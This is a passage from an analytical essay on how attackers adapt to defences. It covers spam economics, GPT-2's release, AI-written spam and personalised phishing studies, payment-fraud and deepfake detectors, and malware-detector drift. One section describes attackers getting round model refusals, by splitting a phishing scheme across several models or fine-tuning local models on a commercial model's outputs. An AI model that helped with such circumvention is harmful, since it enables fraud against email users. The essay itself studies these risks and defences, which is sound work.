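| Gmail | 68 | $0.20 | −$0.80 |
| Yahoo | 17 | $0.05 | −$0.95 |
| Hotmail | 0 | $0.00 | −$1.00 |

The text, the botnet and the readers' demand for cheap pills are the same in every row. With these numbers, the campaign breaks even when 333 messages in a million reach an inbox, so a provider can make it unprofitable without blocking every message. The table isn't a fair ranking of the four products, because it reflects one campaign and the Barracuda appliance ran on slightly lax settings.

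Storm probably made most of its money from people with weak filters. If everyone had used Gmail's filter, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and recipients would have had to click on nearly half of them to produce 10,522 visits. An improvement to Gmail's filter would therefore have reduced Storm's revenue very little, while the same improvement at a small provider with no real filter might have reduced it a lot.

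### When better filters bring more spam

*Spamalytics* mentions that filters had pushed spammers to send more messages, and cites an estimate of over 120 billion a day. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* offers an economic explanation, in which spammers compete for readers' limited attention and new ones keep joining until there is no more profit to be made. A better filter blocks everyone's spam, so a message that does get through has less competition in the inbox and a better chance of making a sale, which attracts more spammers.

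In an invented example, a group of people receive 1,000 spam messages a day in their inboxes and buy ten things from them. Each sale earns the sender $50, so the spammers' total income is $500. Sending costs $1 per thousand messages, and spammers keep joining until they spend $500 between them and send 500,000 messages, of which one in 500 gets through. The provider then improves its filter so that only one in 1,200 does. With just 500 messages in their inboxes, people notice more of them and buy 12 things. Income rises to $600, so the spammers now send 600,000 messages, 20% more than before, although half as many reach inboxes.

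This only works if people buy more when they see less spam. If a clearer inbox led to fewer sales, income would fall and spammers would send less. The condition seems plausible for an inbox full of spam but much less plausible for one that gets one or two spam messages a week, so the effect should weaken as filters improve. The long-run figures are loosely consistent with this. Rao and Reiley put spam at 88% of all email in 2010, while Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing reports* give 45% for 2025. The two figures may use different methods, and spam's share also falls when people send more legitimate email.

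*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* proposes raising spammers' costs instead. A spammer can see for free which messages a public filter blocks, and adjust. If providers filled spammers' address lists with realistic robot accounts, spammers would waste effort on them and have trouble telling what worked.

Much of the harm from spam comes from the race between senders and filters, as it did with high-speed trading. Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. A count of the spam that reaches inboxes omits what providers spend to keep that number low.

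### The release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. The company published a small version but held back the full one because it feared, among other things, that people would use it to automate spam and phishing, impersonate others and write misleading news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

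The formula suggests that GPT-2 had little to offer a bulk spammer. Storm's operators wrote a template once, and their software varied the wording across hundreds of millions of messages. Writing each message therefore already took almost no effort, and the main obstacle was getting past filters, which check the sender's record as well as the wording. Personalized messages were a more serious worry because a person has to write each one, but GPT-2 was hard to steer and couldn't look up recipients.

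The staged release may still have been reasonable, since it did OpenAI little harm and gave others some months to build detectors. The lack of misuse by November is also weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. But OpenAI based the decision mainly on how well the model wrote, and nobody had measured how much spam of that quality the filters of 2019 would let through.

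### How much spam AI now writes

Spammers eventually adopted language models. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI wrote at least 51% of spam by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which the sender typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, they estimated at least 14%. The team came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, the company whose appliance Kanich and colleagues had tested.

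A finished email carries no reliable sign of whether a person or an AI wrote it, so to check its detectors, the team assumed that people had written practically all spam sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any of those emails that a detector flagged as AI-written was almost certainly a false alarm, and the share flagged gave the detector's false-alarm rate. The team also tested the detectors on emails it had generated with AI. It then ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of real emails from February 2022 to April 2025. All three showed a steady rise in the share of AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release. The 51% and 14% come from the most precise detector, which rarely flags human writing but misses some AI text, so the true shares in the sample are probably higher.

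The sample contains only messages that Barracuda had detected, so it can't show what got past the filter. If a filter receives 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written spam messages, and catches 900 of the AI-written ones and 990 of the human-written ones, AI accounts for 48% of the caught messages and 91% of those that reach an inbox. If it catches 990 of the AI-written ones and 900 of the human-written ones instead, AI accounts for 52% of the caught messages and only 9% of those that reach an inbox. The share among caught messages is nearly the same in both cases. The title of Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) is therefore misleading, though its text refers more precisely to the junk folder.

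The AI-written emails had fewer grammatical mistakes and a more formal tone than the others, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks. Storm had used templates to do a cruder version of this in 2008. Hao told Columbia's news service that the polish makes spam harder to detect (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). That may well be true, but the sample can't confirm it because it contains only spam that was detected.

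### What gets through and who clicks

For *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, researchers at Teesside University had GPT-4o write 63 phishing emails and sent them to accounts at three providers. Yahoo let through 10%, Gmail 86% and Outlook 96%. GPT-4o's writing ability was the same each time, so testing the model alone would not have revealed this ninefold difference.

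The Outlook result is surprising because its predecessor, Hotmail, had let none of Storm's pharmacy spam into the inbox. Millions of messages from infected computers may be much easier to filter than a few dozen from a sender with no bad record. If so, the Teesside figures are a fair guide to small, targeted attacks but probably overstate how easily large campaigns reach the inbox.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) measured how people respond to such emails in a much larger experiment, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to more than 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For about 3,300 of them, a script searched the web for the person's email address, and language models used the results to write a profile and then a personal message, at a cost of about three cents per person.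 Of these people, 10.0% clicked on the link, compared with 3.9% of those who got a generic email. An experienced researcher who spent seven minutes on each message got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails.

The university had put the sending server on its spam filter's list of trusted senders, so the experiment did not measure how many such emails a working filter would stop. The comparison of 10.0% with 3.9% also exaggerates the effect of personalization, because everyone who got a personal email had information about themselves online, while most of those who got a generic one did not. Among people with such information online, about 6% clicked on the generic emails, so personalization a little less than doubled the click rate.

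Even so, the gain is large enough to matter to some attackers. Personalizing a hundred emails costs $3 and brings about four extra clicks, or 75 cents a click. A visit to Storm's pharmacy was worth about 13 cents to the sender, so personalization wouldn't have paid there even without a filter. It would pay easily if a click could lead to a company's payroll system. If a filter stopped nine of every ten messages, each extra click would cost $7.50, which would deter only attackers with low-value targets.

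*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) covers AI as both sender and filter. In a test with 101 participants, personalized emails that AI had produced without help had a 54% click rate, the same as emails from human experts. The rate for ordinary phishing emails was 12%. The study estimates that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. In a separate test of filtering, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sorted 381 emails into phishing and legitimate ones. It classified 97% correctly and never flagged a legitimate email.

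Because f and r multiply, the filter can cancel out the attacker's progress. When an attacker's click rate rises from 12% to 54%, the number of clicks stays the same if the filter cuts delivery from 20% to 4.4%. A filter as good as Claude was in this test would cut delivery further. However, the test used a fixed set of emails, and a real spammer would rewrite the ones Claude caught. A filter also helps only the people whose provider runs it, and running a large model on every incoming email costs money.

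### Whether safety is a property of the model

The filter's importance is central to a dispute about where protection against misuse belongs. The 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses phishing as its first example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment or linked page, which the model writing the text has no access to. Making a model refuse to write phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse to write any emails, which would also prevent legitimate uses such as marketing.

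Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse must be mainly outside the model, at the points where attacks arrive. For phishing, they recommend email scanners and blacklists of harmful links, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They still support testing what models can do, but mainly to give defenders early warning. They would judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools.

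In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the way people deploy it. He wrote that working out which takes care, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used. They also defend refusing to produce any nude images, because a model can't tell whether the person shown has agreed and a blanket refusal blocks little legitimate use. Refusing to write any emails would block a great deal. This concession helps O'Keefe, because it means a model can be the right place for a safeguard even when it lacks context, depending on how much legitimate use the safeguard would block.

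For phishing, the evidence mostly favors Narayanan and Kapoor. A model's refusals might discourage a casual spammer, but Czybik and colleagues used openly available models on their own computers to write thousands of personalized phishing emails. They improved these models with sample phishing emails from GPT-4o, a commercial model whose maker forbids such use.

The argument from missing context is weaker for AI agents than it was for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that finds the targets, writes the emails, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the context of the whole scheme. Its developer can train it to refuse that job without making it refuse to write ordinary emails. A careful attacker could still split the work among several models so that none has enough context to refuse. If all the requests go through one company's service, the company may be able to connect them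 by reviewing the whole account, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than judging each request separately. Nobody can do that review when a model runs on the attacker's own computer, and the recipient's filter is still the main defense in that case.

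## Payment fraud and fake identities

A phishing email that gets past the spam filter often leads to a fraudulent payment, which the bank can still try to stop. When a customer pays, a program scores the payment's fraud risk in a fraction of a second by comparing it with the customer's past behavior and with known frauds. The score might depend on the amount, the time, the device and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. A £40 supermarket purchase from the customer's usual phone scores low, while a £4,000 transfer to a stranger from a new phone scores high.

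The bank sets cutoffs for these scores. It approves low-scoring payments, asks for more proof of identity when the score is higher, and holds or refuses the most suspicious payments. Stricter cutoffs catch more fraud but interrupt more payments from honest customers.

### A detector that gets worse without changing

Suppose a detector catches 99% of fraudulent payments and flags 1% of honest ones, and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Out of a million payments, it catches 990 of the 1,000 frauds but also flags 9,990 honest payments. Only about 9% of its alerts point to fraud, because honest payments are much more common.

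Fraudsters then learn what the detector flags. They might split large payments into small ones, or leave a stolen account alone for a few weeks before using it. Eventually the detector catches only 60% of fraud.

| Out of a million payments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 990 | 600 |
| Frauds missed | 10 | 400 |
| Honest payments flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9.0% | 5.7% |
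| Share of all payments classified correctly | 99.00% | 98.96% |

The share of fraud that gets through has risen from 1% to 40%, although nobody has changed the detector. Staff who review alerts would see only 4% fewer of them, and overall accuracy would barely move. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a program that approved every payment would score 99.9%.

### Why banks find out late

The bank learns about most of the 400 missed frauds only when customers complain, which may be weeks later for a stolen card and much longer for a scam. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts a fraud when a bank confirms it. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) warns that many of the investment and romance scams in its 2025 figures probably began earlier, sometimes by years. Romance scam victims made almost ten payments each on average, often starting with small ones. Until the victim reports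 the scam, the bank's records show those payments as legitimate, and a detector trained on the records will learn to approve similar ones.

Late reports also make a failing detector look better than it is. If a bank catches 600 of 1,000 frauds and customers have reported only 100 of the 400 missed ones after a month, the bank knows of 700 frauds. It would put its detection rate at 86% when the true rate is 60%. The bank also may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate.

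Fraudsters use this time to adapt. British banks often ask online shoppers for a one-time passcode, so fraudsters now talk customers into revealing it. UK Finance says the codes have still reduced the average loss from remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online, by phone or by mail. That average fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled, to a record 3.2 million.

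Bank transfer fraud has shifted in a similar way. Banks now check whether the recipient's name matches the account, which helps a customer who means to pay a lawyer but has a fraudster's account number. The check does little for someone who is tricked into investing with a fake firm. Scams that redirect a payment from its intended recipient fell from over half of losses on transfers that customers were tricked into making in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Meanwhile, losses from investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams all reached record highs.

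### Losses per £100 spent

In card fraud, a criminal usually makes a payment with someone else's card or card details. In authorized push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. UK Finance reports the two separately, and for cards it also gives losses as a share of spending.

| Year | Card fraud losses | Card fraud losses per £100 spent | Losses on transfers victims were tricked into making |
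|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £574.2m | 7.6p | £420.7m |
| 2021 | £524.5m | 6.3p | £583.2m |
| 2022 | £556.3m | 6.0p | £485.2m |
| 2023 | £551.3m | 5.8p | £459.7m |
| 2024 | £592.5m | 6.0p | £484.0m |
| 2025 | £594.9m | 5.7p | £576.4m |

The industry tracks fraud losses as a share of spending because more payments give fraudsters more to steal, even if defenses stay equally good. Open Banking (2026), the British body that sets standards for apps that pay directly from a bank account, says banks report that fraud on these payments is growing broadly in line with payment volume. Card fraud losses in pounds fell only 4% between 2016 and 2025, but losses per £100 spent fell by about a third, from 8.4p to 5.7p.

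The loss rate is an opponent-indexed measure, since each year's figure reflects how the banks did against that year's fraudsters. It would have shown that the detector in the example was failing, though only once customers had reported their losses. But the rate can also fall while harm rises. Card losses per £100 fell by a third while the number of card fraud cases rose from 1.8 million to 3.8 million. Banks refund almost all of these losses, but each case still means a canceled card and some worry for the customer.

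UK Finance also estimates that banks prevented 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025. Criminals tried to steal about a fifth more in 2025 than in 2016, so banks had to stop a larger share just to keep losses level. These percentages are less certain than the loss figures because they depend on estimates of what blocked fraudsters would have taken.

Payment fraud losses in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but the fraud rate stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments, according to figures the European Banking Authority publishes with the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* puts fraudulent bank transfers at €2.5 billion, up 24%, and card fraud at €1.3 billion, up 4%. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment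 fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that criminals made most of the fraudulent card payments themselves, while transfer fraud mainly involved customers who had been tricked.

The European rate of 0.002% isn't comparable with Britain's 0.057% for cards. A loss of €4.2 billion at that rate implies around €200 trillion of payments, or several hundred thousand euros per resident, so large transfers between companies must make up most of the total. Losses that are serious for households therefore have little effect on the rate. The rate also doesn't show who bears the losses. Customers bore about 85% of European losses on transfers in 2024, according to FinTech Global's *Payment fraud hits €4.2bn as criminals adapt to SCA*, whereas British victims of tricked transfers got back 61% of the money in 2025.

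### Fake faces and cloned voices

Fraudsters also need accounts to receive stolen money, preferably in someone else's name. A bank that opens accounts online usually compares the applicant's face with the photo on an identity document and checks that a live person is in front of the camera. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes how a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, can defeat both checks. The fraudster makes the movements the bank requests while software overlays the victim's face on the fraudster's in real time.

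Deepfakes can also persuade people to pay. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake (Raza, 2026, *The Deepfakes We Missed*).

Deepfake detectors do very well on the benchmarks researchers built for them, but much worse on recent material. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected videos, audio recordings and images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. They tested three openly available detectors for each medium and reported the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

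| Medium | Average AUC on older benchmarks | Average AUC on 2024 material |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The drop probably overstates how badly detectors do on everyday fakes, because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. Commercial detectors also did better than open ones. The best correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images, though the audio figure may be too high because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some recordings. Open detectors can catch up. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that one of the open image detectors reached 81% after more careful tuning.

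*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on videos of people speaking, made with seven generators from 2025 and 2026. One detector's AUC fell from 0.94 on an earlier benchmark to 0.50 on these videos, and the best of the nine detectors reached 0.70. The earlier benchmark contains altered faces, while the new videos are entirely synthetic, so the detectors faced a different kind of fake as well as a newer one.

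Researchers usually score fake-voice detectors by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine recordings. Guessing gives 50%. In *Fake Speech Wild*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a 2019 benchmark. Its error was 0.22% on that benchmark and 32.51% on Chinese speech from social media. The best result on the social media speech was 11.58%, after training on newer fakes and some similar material.

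In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent cloned speech through Zoom, WeChat and five other call services. A detector trained on the 2019 benchmark had an average error of 49.4%, about the same as guessing. It did no better on the recordings before they went through the calls, so call quality can't explain the failure. Training on matching material cut the error to 6.8%.

### Whether the fakes have become undetectable

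The gains from retraining suggest that many detectors fail because they rely on outdated clues, and that the new fakes still contain others. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) cautions that an unchanged detector can do worse after a generator is updated even if the speech is still distinguishable from a real voice. But retraining doesn't always help. Shykula and colleagues raised their best detector's AUC on Google's Veo 3.1 from 0.77 to 0.96 by retraining it on clips from one generator, but retraining it on clips from another lowered its average AUC across all the generators.

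Newer generators aren't always harder to detect. In *RVCBench* (2026), one detector's error rate was 49% on a voice generator called MOSS but 11% on what appears to be its later version. The same detector made no errors on one generator and did worse than guessing on another.

Defenders have also caught up with older fakes. In 2022, researchers released In-the-Wild, a collection of real-world voice fakes. Xie and colleagues report that detectors trained on the 2019 benchmark had error rates above 60% on it. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports an error rate of 1.2% for the best detector on the same collection. This improvement means researchers can no longer use In-the-Wild to tell which detectors will cope with new voices.

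British fraud figures don't yet show a wave of successful deepfakes at account opening. Losses from criminals opening card accounts with stolen or fake documents fell from £31.8 million in 2023 to £16.1 million in 2025. Telephone banking fraud fell to a record low of £7.9 million, which UK Finance attributes partly to voice recognition and partly to fewer people banking by phone. But voice recognition may not remain effective. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a system that wrongly accepted only 0.01% of ordinary speakers but accepted many cloned voices.

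The largest gap in this evidence is recordings of actual scam calls. Raza points out that phone companies and the police hold these recordings, so researchers test detectors on social media clips or on fakes they make themselves.

### Rules that require a fixed accuracy

Suppose a regulator required banks to use voice detectors with an error rate of at most 1%. Xie and colleagues' detector would pass easily on the 2019 benchmark but fail badly on social media speech. The rule would have to specify which fakes to test detectors on and how recent they must be. For example, it could require an error rate of at most 5% on voices from the ten most popular generators of the past six months, but someone would have to rebuild the test twice a year.

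The rule would also have to specify how many of the test items are fake. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 image detectors on 100 images, 79 of them fake. A program that calls every image fake would get 79% accuracy on this test but be useless at a bank. Even good detectors raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. The paper *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), from a company that sells detectors, cites a leaderboard on which 13 systems score above 95%. If a detector classified 95% of both real and fake callers correctly, and one caller in 1,000 was fake, only about 2% of the callers it flagged would be fake.

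*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) reports that a leading detector's errors rose sharply on voice generators from 2024, especially in conversational speech, which is what banks hear on the phone. The paper recommends adjusting cutoffs over time and using detectors to trigger further checks, not as the main barrier to a payment. A fixed minimum standard can still exclude detectors that miss even old fakes, which fraudsters can keep using cheaply.

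A bank can also ask the person on camera to make a random gesture that face-swapping software may struggle with. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested such gestures in 108 live sessions and found that they improved detection overall, but the effect depended on the attacker's setup. A bank would have to retest its gestures as the software improves. If it relies on staff to recognize fake voices, they are now more likely to suspect an honest customer who phones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) found that people recognized fake voices about as well as in 2021, but their accuracy on genuine voices had fallen from 73% to 64%.

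### Does fraud move to the weakest bank?

Fraudsters can also respond to a better detector by attacking a different bank. Suppose banks A and B each face 500 attempts a month and stop 90% of them, so each suffers 50 frauds. Bank A then improves its detector and stops 95%. If the fraudsters keep attacking both banks equally, A's frauds fall to 25 and the total falls from 100 to 75. If they all switch to B, A suffers none, B suffers 100 and the total doesn't change.

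In that second case, B's losses double although its detector and the fraudsters' skills have not changed. B might conclude that its detector had failed, unless it noticed that 10% of attempts were still getting through and that there were twice as many attempts. The two banks' combined losses would depend only on the weaker bank, and A's investment would protect only A.

Some European evidence fits this pattern. For many payments, the EEA requires strong customer authentication, meaning two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require this authentication and many sellers don't use it. Fraudsters also target exempt payments. The comparison doesn't prove that the rule pushed fraud abroad, because payments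 to sellers outside the EEA may always have been riskier. nocash.ro's *The future of fraud fighting* (2026), which summarizes a report by the payments company EBA Clearing, says that fraudsters exploit whichever channel has the weakest defenses, but it doesn't measure how much fraud moves.

The British figures suggest that displacement is at most partial. The overseas share of losses on British cards fell from 32% in 2016 to 25% in 2025, when it should have risen if better controls at home had simply pushed card fraud overseas. Losses from criminals breaking into online, mobile and telephone banking fell from £199.5 million in 2021 to £104.4 million in 2025, and losses on transfers that victims were tricked into making also fell slightly. The most recent year looks more like displacement, since break-in losses fell 27% while losses on tricked transfers rose 19%, though some of those scams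 began in earlier years.

These figures compare countries and types of fraud, not individual banks. If fraud moved from one British bank to another, UK Finance's totals would stay the same. A better test would be whether fraud attempts at other banks rise in the weeks after one bank tightens its checks.

Banks depend on each other even if fraudsters never switch targets. A tricked customer at a careful bank often sends the money to an account at another bank, which may have opened it for someone using a stolen identity and a fake face. The careful bank can't fix the other bank's identity checks, but it can send a warning through a shared system that UK Finance describes, giving the other bank a chance to freeze the money before the fraudster moves it.

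## Malware detection and its decline over time

Researchers have few real recordings of scam calls, but they have millions of dated samples of malware, or malicious software. They can train a detector on one year's malware and measure how well it detects malware from later years.

To train a detector, researchers first collect files and label them malicious or benign. The labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. Studies of Android apps often count an app as malware if at least four products flag it, and as benign if none does. The researchers then turn each app into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it uses, and a learning algorithm finds which features separate the two groups. They test the detector on apps they kept out of the training data.

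Many studies chose those test apps at random, which makes the test too easy. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a family has 100 versions, released over three years, and a random tenth of all apps goes into the test. About 90 versions will be in the training data, including some of the newest, so the detector only has to recognize about ten near-copies. In real use, a detector has to recognize new versions before anyone has labeled them, and it encounters whole families that didn't exist when it was trained.

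### Testing in order of time

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this had inflated published scores. It tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It scored each detector by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and R is recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1.

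TESSERACT identified two sources of bias in tests of malware detectors. Temporal bias arises when the training data includes apps newer than those in the test. Spatial bias arises when the test contains an unrealistic share of malware. Estimates of the real share on Android ranged from 6% to 19%, and the paper used 10%. MaMaDroid's best published score, 0.99, came from data that was 86% malware.

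| Detector | Share of malware in training and test | F1 with dates mixed | F1 when trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Drebin | 10% | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.83 | 0.32 |

With a realistic share of malware, ordering the data by time cut Drebin's F1 score by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. When 90% of the apps were malware, the same change made almost no difference, because F1 is nearly useless on such data. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 there, but only 0.18 on data that was 10% malware.

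Most of the errors were missed malware. Averaged over the two years, about 75% of the apps Drebin flagged were malware, but Drebin caught only 48% of the malware and MaMaDroid caught 20%.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for future tests. All training data must be older than all test data, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. The malware and the benign apps must also come from the same period. If the malware is mostly older, a detector can score well just by telling old apps from new ones.

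### One number for performance over time

A detector tested in this way has a separate score for each month, which makes it hard to compare with another. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced the area under time, or AUT. It is the mean of the averages of neighboring scores. For N periods with scores f₁ to f_N,

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_(N−1) + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

Suppose a detector scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.70 in four successive periods. The averages of neighboring scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.725, and the mean of these averages, the AUT, is about 0.81. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.948, 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905 for a Windows detector over four periods between June 2023 and December 2024. The detector's AUT is about 0.93.

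The AUT does not reflect whether a detector improved or declined. A detector that improved from 0.70 to 0.95 would also get 0.81, as would one that stayed at 0.81 throughout. Someone deciding when to replace a detector needs the individual scores, especially the last one.

The length of the test also affects the result. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) extended the original study to 259,230 apps and four years of testing. Drebin scored 0.85 with dates mixed and had an AUT of 0.50 over the 48 months. But its AUT was 0.75 for the first three months and 0.14 for the last three, so the 48-month figure describes neither period well. A deep-learning version of Drebin scored higher over the first two years (0.64 against 0.61), but the two were practically level over all four.

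Retraining slows the decline but requires a lot of labeling. When Kan and colleagues added every new app to Drebin's training data each month, its AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.79, but this took 201,490 labels. By an estimate they cite, an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand, so it would need nearly seven years of labeling to keep one detector current for four years. Labeling only the 1% of apps whose classification was least certain took 1,993 labels, or 25 days of work, and raised the AUT to 0.63. Labels from antivirus products take less work to obtain, but they can take about a year to settle, so a detector trained on them relies on late information, as a bank's fraud detector does.

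### How fast detectors decline now

Newer data suggests the speed of the decline varies a lot. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, over 64 weeks. They trained a detector on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. It caught 94% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign files, so a gap of a few weeks between training and use seems to do little harm.

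The same detector did worse on malware from 75 families that were missing from its training data, and worse still on a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. Joyce and colleagues measured how precise the detector stayed as it caught more of the malware, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on the whole dataset scored 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the challenge set. Part of the drop on the challenge set comes from the mix of files, since half the files in the ordinary test were malicious and only about 2% were in the challenge test. But the new families made up an even smaller share of their test, under 1%, and the detector scored much higher on them, so the challenge files do seem to be harder.

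Even the challenge set contains only malware that the products eventually caught. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as benign if no product flagged it on a later scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. Malware that no product ever caught would therefore count as benign, and a detector that flagged it would lose points.

Over longer periods, Android malware detectors do much worse. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, gathered over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on the first two years. The best detector's F1 score was 0.97 on apps from those years, 0.59 on apps from 2016–2017 and 0.47 on apps from 2018–2025. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, trained on 2013 alone and reported F1 scores of 0.92 for 2014, 0.40 for 2016–2017 and 0.36 for 2018–2025. The two studies share several researchers and draw on the same archive of apps, so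 they don't independently confirm each other. The scores also vary widely between years, and one detector that combined several kinds of features did better on 2018–2025 than on 2016–2017. Retraining on 400 newly labeled apps a month helped, but the better of two methods still fell from 0.96 to 0.71.

Windows malware seems to change more slowly than Android malware. The Windows detector in *AsmRAG* lost only about four points in a year and a half, and Kan and colleagues also found less decline on Windows files than on Android apps. They suggest that Windows itself changes more slowly than Android.

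*Trident* (2026) attributes the decline to malware authors, who adapt to each improvement in detection as spammers do. But Kamol and colleagues found that benign apps had drifted further from their 2013 form than malware had, especially in their structure. Even so, the errors are mostly missed malware. In Haque and colleagues' study, the best detector's false alarms fell slightly over time, while the share of malware it missed rose from 2% to 51% and then 64%. New malware had stopped resembling the old, either because its authors were avoiding detection or because Android had changed, and these studies can't separate the two causes.

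The 51% figure is a useful warning for rules about AI models. Suppose a rule required a developer to add safeguards once half of the malware written with its model got past a detector trained in 2014, and the detector was never updated. Malware from 2016–2017, written without a language model, would already have met that condition. Nearly any competent model would count as dangerous under such a test, because the detector was out of date.

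Time-aware tests also depend on their data more than a single AUT suggests. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found very different results on two standard Android datasets that cover the same period. File dates can also be wrong. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) found that the creation date stored in a Windows program is often unreliable, in benign files about as often as in malicious ones. Researchers therefore use the date when a file first reached VirusTotal, but that shows only that the file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor also tried to predict the VirusTotal date from a file's contents, but none of their models could usefully sort files by date.

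### Malware that AI helped to write

Language models could speed up the decline in detection by making malware easier to write and rewrite. Criminals and state-backed groups have started to use them for this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers had begun using AI-enabled malware in real operations within the past year. The group's February update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described productivity gains in malware development, along with early signs and proofs of concept.

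The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 goes further, describing in its summary a move to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models by attackers. But its detailed account calls their use of AI to hide malware "often experimental" and lists only four malware families as examples. It also describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that queries Google's Gemini model while it runs. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in its own app store. A company may be able to cut off malware that depends on its model, but this doesn't help against code that a model wrote beforehand.

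These reports establish that people use AI-assisted malware, but they don't measure how often it gets past detectors or whether it does so more often than other malware. The steep falls in the Android studies don't show this either, because much of the decline had happened by 2017. A better test would take AI-assisted and ordinary malware from the same month and compare how much of each the current antivirus products miss. The difference would measure how much risk AI adds against current defenses.

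### Antivirus certificates with a date

Commercial antivirus products are a more realistic opponent than a detector from 2014 because their makers keep updating them. Independent laboratories test these products regularly and also have to keep changing the tests. *Test Modules under Windows*, from the German testing institute AV-TEST, explains that products must fend off the latest attacks instead of simulated ones.

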